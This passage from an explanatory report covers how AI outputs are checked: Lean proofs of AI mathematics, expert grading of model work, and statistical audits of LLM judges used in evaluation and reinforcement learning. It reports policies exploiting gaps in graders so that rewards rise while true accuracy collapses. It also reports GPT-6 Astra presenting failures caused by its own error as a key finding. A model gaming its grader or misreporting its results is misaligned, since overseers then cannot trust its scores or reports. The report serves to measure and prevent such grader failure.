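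Readers also have to check what the Lean code proves, because they might easily assume that a Lean file published with a paper covers its main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper.

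Mathematicians have to read any argument that the formal proofs don't cover. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems that February, acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In the October release, OpenAI had to revise 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

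Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the essay *Proofs and Prompts*, argues that accepting a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results but doesn't think he knows they are true until he has studied them. This is a fair point about understanding, since a reader can accept a verified theorem without knowing why it holds. But trusting Lean is different from trusting a person's reputation, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check.

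Checking a formal proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has 13 million lines, and the writer of the Xena post ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. It compiled on a machine Anthropic then lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most papers need far less computing power. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers, which few could have done two years earlier.

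### Having an expert inspect the work

No test suite or formal statement defines a good research plan or a clear chart. The most direct way to check such work is to give it to someone who does the job and ask whether they could use it.

Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the outputs by hand against a rubric of what they would require from an employee. Someone can hand a task over to a model only when the output meets every criterion, so extra material can't make up for a serious fault, whereas a high total was enough in the rubric training described earlier.

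In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs from an employee. Meeting 65% of the criteria also doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones.

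One of the faults shows what experts can add. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would have earned a mark under a rubric that required a clearly stated key finding. An expert who wondered why so many answers were missing would check the settings and discover that the finding was an artefact of the output limit.

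Hong and colleagues' other example depends more on taste. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to make a graphic to match. Its chart was too crowded to get its message across, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. The model apparently didn't pick up what made the examples work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two are almost tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

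One likely reason for this difference is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can grade easily. In the October round, the models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needs judgement. Two models can do equally well on the first kind of work and differ on the second. But the averages come from only about a dozen tasks at one organisation, so a few unusual results could account for part of the 17 points.

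No model passed any task, but Epoch had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing nearly all the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the job.

Experts make mistakes too. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their projects had once merged, which shows how much verdicts can vary. Experts also rarely check everything. Someone reading a research report may recalculate one suspicious number and accept the others because they look reasonable. The students and readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after training had made those answers more convincing, and experts with little time are probably also vulnerable to this.

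Experts can't fully check some work by inspecting it. They can tell that a research plan is incoherent, but they can't tell whether a coherent plan will produce useful results until someone carries it out. Until then, they are comparing it with plans that succeeded.

### Cost, coverage and speed

| | Running tests | Proof in Lean | Expert inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Writing good tests; each run is then cheap | Writing the formal statement and proof, now often with AI | An expert's time for every output |
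| What it covers | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Every case within the formal statement | Any fault that the expert notices, including unexpected ones |
| What people still assume | Other inputs will work too | The statement means what they intended | The parts nobody examined are as good as the rest |
| Speed | Usually seconds or minutes | Usually minutes; very large proofs need powerful machines | Minutes for a small patch, hours or days for research |

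Tests are the easiest of the three methods to use in training, where a grader may have to mark millions of outputs. A developer can reuse the same test suite for every attempt at a problem, but each attempt also gives the model another chance to find a gap in the suite. Experts can notice faults that nobody planned for, but they are too slow to grade every output.

Lean makes especially good use of an expert's time when the theorem's statement is short, because the expert can read the statement instead of the proof. Nobody could read all 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem takes only a few lines to state, and an expert who read them would notice a mistake such as allowing zero. With a pull request, tests let maintainers skip patches that clearly fail, but they still have to read the code of those that pass.

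## How to measure the gap between the grade and the truth

Experts, tests and proofs can't grade every output, but a developer can use them to check a small sample. That is enough to estimate how far a grader's scores are from the truth, whether the grader is a rule checker, a judge or a person with a rubric.

### An audit with 150 checks

Suppose a judge accepts 900 of a model's 1,000 outputs, which gives the model a score of 90%. An auditor can test this score in five steps:

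1. Choose a held-out check, such as hidden tests for code, answers from a separate source for maths, or an expert for a chart. It shouldn't share the judge's likely mistakes, so another judge is usually a poor choice.
2. Draw one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones. A single random sample of 150 would contain only about 15 rejected outputs, too few to show how often the judge rejects right answers.
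3. Shuffle the samples together and check each output without seeing the judge's verdict or explanation, because people may defer to it.
4. Scale the results up to all 1,000 outputs and calculate the judge's error rates.
5. If the judge supplies the reward in training, repeat the audit on the policy's new outputs as training proceeds.

Suppose 20 of 100 accepted outputs turn out to be wrong, and 5 of 50 rejected ones turn out to be right.

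| | Checked | Right | Wrong | Estimated right in total | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (900) | 100 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 180 |
| Rejected (100) | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 90 |
| All (1,000) | 150 | 85 | 65 | 730 | 270 |

The model's estimated accuracy is 73%, although the judge accepts 90% of its outputs. The judge accepts 720 of the 730 right outputs (a true positive rate of 0.99) and 180 of the 270 wrong ones (a false positive rate of 0.67). Its discrimination, the difference between these rates, is only 0.32.

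Step 4 scales the counts because the auditor checked half of the rejected outputs but only a ninth of the accepted ones. Without scaling, accuracy would come out at 85/150, or 57%, and the false positive rate at 20/65, or 0.31.

A different sample would give somewhat different results. The standard error of the accuracy estimate, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is

√(0.9² × 0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 0.036

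This gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 66% to 80%, well below the reported 90%. The interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.75 for the false positive rate and 0.23 to 0.41 for discrimination. Nearly all of the uncertainty about accuracy comes from the accepted outputs, so checking 400 of them instead of 100 would halve the accuracy interval, while checking the other 50 rejected outputs would hardly narrow it.

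A sample with no errors does not rule out a substantial false positive rate. If all 100 sampled outputs had been right, up to about 3% of the 900 accepted outputs, or 27, could still be wrong. With 90 wrong outputs among the rejected ones, the false positive rate could then be as high as 27/117, or 0.23.

These intervals also assume that the check is correct. If an expert wrongly fails 5% of right outputs, a true accuracy of 77% will look like 73%. Having a second expert recheck some of the sample gives an idea of the size of this error.

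### Why agreement hides the problem

The judge's verdicts match the truth on 810 of the 1,000 outputs, or 81%. Developers usually report this kind of figure as the judge's agreement with people. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that accepted every output would reach 73%.

Agreement also depends on the share of outputs that are right. The table shows the agreement the same judge would reach on other sets of outputs if its error rates stayed the same.

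| Share of outputs that are right | Agreement of this judge | Agreement of a judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 73% | 81% | 73% |
| 30% | 53% | 30% |

A developer who tests the judge on a strong model's outputs could therefore report 95% agreement for a judge that accepts two thirds of wrong answers.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the same objection to precision and F1, a common score that combines precision with the true positive rate. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. For the judge in the example, it is 0.88 if "right" is the positive class and 0.49 if "wrong" is. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends choosing judges by discrimination or by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the share of right outputs that the judge marks right and the share of wrong outputs that it marks wrong. For the example judge,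 balanced accuracy is 0.66.

Discrimination also determines how clearly a judge can separate two models. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the difference between their pass rates is the difference in their accuracy multiplied by its discrimination. With a discrimination of 0.32, a model that is 10 points more accurate gets a pass rate only 3.2 points higher.

Discrimination alone isn't enough to describe a grader. A judge that accepts 32% of right outputs and no wrong ones also has a discrimination of 0.32, but it would be much safer in training because it would never reward a policy for a wrong output. An audit should therefore report both how often the grader rejects right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones.

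### Reusing an audit for another model

Once an auditor knows a judge's error rates, it is tempting to use them to correct later scores without any new checks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.90 − 0.67)/0.32, or 73%. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the error rates. For a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9, a false positive rate of 0.3 and a pass rate of 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human-checked outputs, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. An auditor can check fewer by starting with a small pilot sample, then focusing on either the right or the wrong outputs, whichever add more to the uncertainty.

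The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new outputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this by having two judges grade two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows the judges' discrimination, meaning how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Judge and subject | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
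|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in maths could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large. Using the same error rates for both models caused one corrected comparison to rank the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

This happens because the correction divides by discrimination, which magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Suppose a second model is also right 73% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 85% of them, so its pass rate is 95%. With the error rates from the first model, the correction gives (0.95 − 0.67)/0.32, or 89%. The second model appears 16 points more accurate than the first, though the two are equally accurate.

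Fiedler gets more reliable comparisons from PPI++, a method that starts from each model's accuracy on human-checked outputs and uses the judge's other verdicts only to adjust that figure. It performed well in simulations even when the judge was poor. But it needs human-checked outputs from every model, so it saves less work than reusing one audit.

### Repeating the audit during training

A policy keeps changing during training, so an old audit can quickly become useless. When Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts in a maths experiment, the judge's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in the run with the mildest effect. Correcting the average final pass rate of 93.8% with the error rates from before training would have given an estimated accuracy of about 92%, but the actual accuracy was 20%.

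Checking only at the start and end of training can miss the best time to stop. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 updates, while the reward kept rising. An auditor who checks a small sample every 50 updates would have several chances to notice the drop.

Zhou also proposes a warning sign available before training, the false positive rate multiplied by the share of outputs that are wrong. This gives the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, which in the example is 0.67 × 0.27, or 0.18. In Zhou's experiments, settings with higher values later showed more inflation. But a low value doesn't make a grader safe. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker's initial error rate didn't predict the harm it did.

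An average error rate can also hide where the errors are concentrated. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without a reference rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained with such a judge would often get no credit for solving the problems it most needs to learn. Sampling easy and hard problems separately would reveal the difference in error rates.

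### Why more judges are a poor substitute

Checks take a lot of work, so a developer may want to audit one judge with another. Suppose a second judge accepts the 720 right outputs that the first accepted and 160 of the 180 wrong ones, and rejects everything else. The two judges agree on 98% of the outputs, and the second judge's estimate of the model's accuracy is 88%. The audit misses most of the first judge's mistakes because the second judge makes them too.

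A large panel has the same problem. Kohli's nine judges were worth only about 2.18 independent votes, and their majority was right on 72% of the items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%, after allowing for some items being harder than others. The first five judges alone provided 1.96 effective votes, and having all nine reason before answering reduced the total to 1.94. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes didn't help much either. Across four datasets, the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

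Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they are independent. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven model families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset.

Disputed labels can't be the whole explanation, because the panel did no better on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with fixed labels. It was worth 1.99 votes there and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. In all of these tasks, the judges chose between two or three options, so they might share fewer mistakes when they grade essays or code.

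Disagreement within a panel still helps an auditor decide which verdicts to check. The majority verdict was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% of the time when they split. An auditor can therefore sample unanimous and split verdicts separately, but still needs to include unanimous ones because 9% of them were wrong.

### What a few real checks buy in training

Developers can also use real checks to supply some of the rewards. Two experiments did this to improve on majority voting, in which the policy answers a question several times and the most common answer is treated as correct. Majority voting can work well at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer and correctly earned nothing. Over a long run, though,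 the policy tends to give the same wrong answers consistently, and majority voting then rewards them.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds one Lean check per question. The policy writes eight answers, and the system translates only the most common one into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, every answer that matches the majority earns the reward. If it fails, the majority answer gets a small penalty, and each other answer earns more the more often it appears among the non-majority answers. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 maths problems.

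| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Majority vote with a Lean check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The Lean check, the translation system mentioned earlier, nearly matched the true answers on every model, even though only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. The judge accepted more of the right answers (96.1%, compared with 88.0% for the Lean check), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right.

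Qwen2.5-7B had the same average score with true answers as with the Lean check, but its scores on individual benchmarks differed. With true answers, it scored 18.3 and 11.3 on two years of the AIME maths competition, compared with 13.8 and 7.5 with the Lean check. The Lean version made up the difference on other benchmarks, mostly MMLU-Pro.

One variant in the paper rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. By the paper's formula, this gives the same rewards as plain majority voting, yet the variant scored 4 points lower on Qwen3-1.7B and 7 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B. Either the two versions differed in some other way, or runs with identical rewards can end up that far apart. If identical rewards can produce gaps that large, the difference between 35.40 and 35.56 means very little.

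Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead obtained true answers for 20% of the problems, looking for those where the true answer would most change the update. Suppose that, of eight answers to the earlier pencil question, five are 149, two are the correct 159 and one is something else. Majority voting rewards 149, but grading against the true answer would reward 159. The distance between the two resulting sets of advantages is 5.3. If none of the eight answers were right, the distance would be only 2.8, because grading against the true answer would remove the reward for a wrong answer without rewarding a right one.

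Computing this change requires the true answer, so the CARE method uses two small classifiers to predict the change from signals such as the spread of answers and the policy's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority answers that seem reliable, obtains labels for the problems where it expects the largest change, and drops the rest. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| True answers used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
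|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by the actual change | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. CARE prevented the collapse and came close to full labelling on the smallest and largest models. Better targeting can't fully explain this, because CARE also beat the method that selected problems using the actual change. That method kept every remaining majority answer, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. Random labelling also worked better when the researchers left out all the problems without true answers. A developer with few labels may therefore gain as much from discarding unreliable rewards as from choosing well which problems to label.

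A few checks can't always compensate for a bad grader. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded policies for the word "python", using a perfect checker on every tenth update slowed the policies' collapse but didn't prevent it. Even where the perfect checker rescued training, the faulty checker's false positive rate usually still rose to 100%. An auditor would therefore also need the policy's accuracy on the held-out check to tell whether it was improving or collapsing.

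### What an evaluation report should state

A reader who sees only "90%, graded by a language model" can't work out any of this. A short statement about the grader would be enough, such as this one for the judge in the example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Grader | The judge's name, version and prompt, and whether it had a reference answer |
| Held-out check | An expert who did not see the verdicts |
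| Outputs audited | This model's own outputs, from the end of training |
| Counts | 20 of 100 accepted outputs were wrong, 5 of 50 rejected ones were right |
| True positive rate | 0.99 (0.97 to 1.00) |
| False positive rate | 0.67 (0.57 to 0.75) |
| Score | 90% accepted, estimated accuracy 73% (66% to 80%) |

The report should also state how many outputs the grader couldn't read. Ray ran a standard format checker on 80 faulty tool calls, and it couldn't parse any of them. It therefore accepted none, which looks like a perfect result but doesn't show whether the checker could recognise a faulty call.

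A report that compares models should give the judge's error rates for each one. Fiedler also recommends reporting how much the judge's discrimination differs between the models, with a confidence interval, before using the same correction for both. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the rates are the same, especially if the sample is small.

For training experiments, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting true accuracy alongside the reward, and the grader's error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. They also ask for results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, because reporting only the best can hide a later collapse. Repeated runs would show whether a gain is larger than chance, and a comparison with random rewards would show whether it came from the grader. They also recommend publishing the individual verdicts so that other researchers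 can repeat the audit with a better check.
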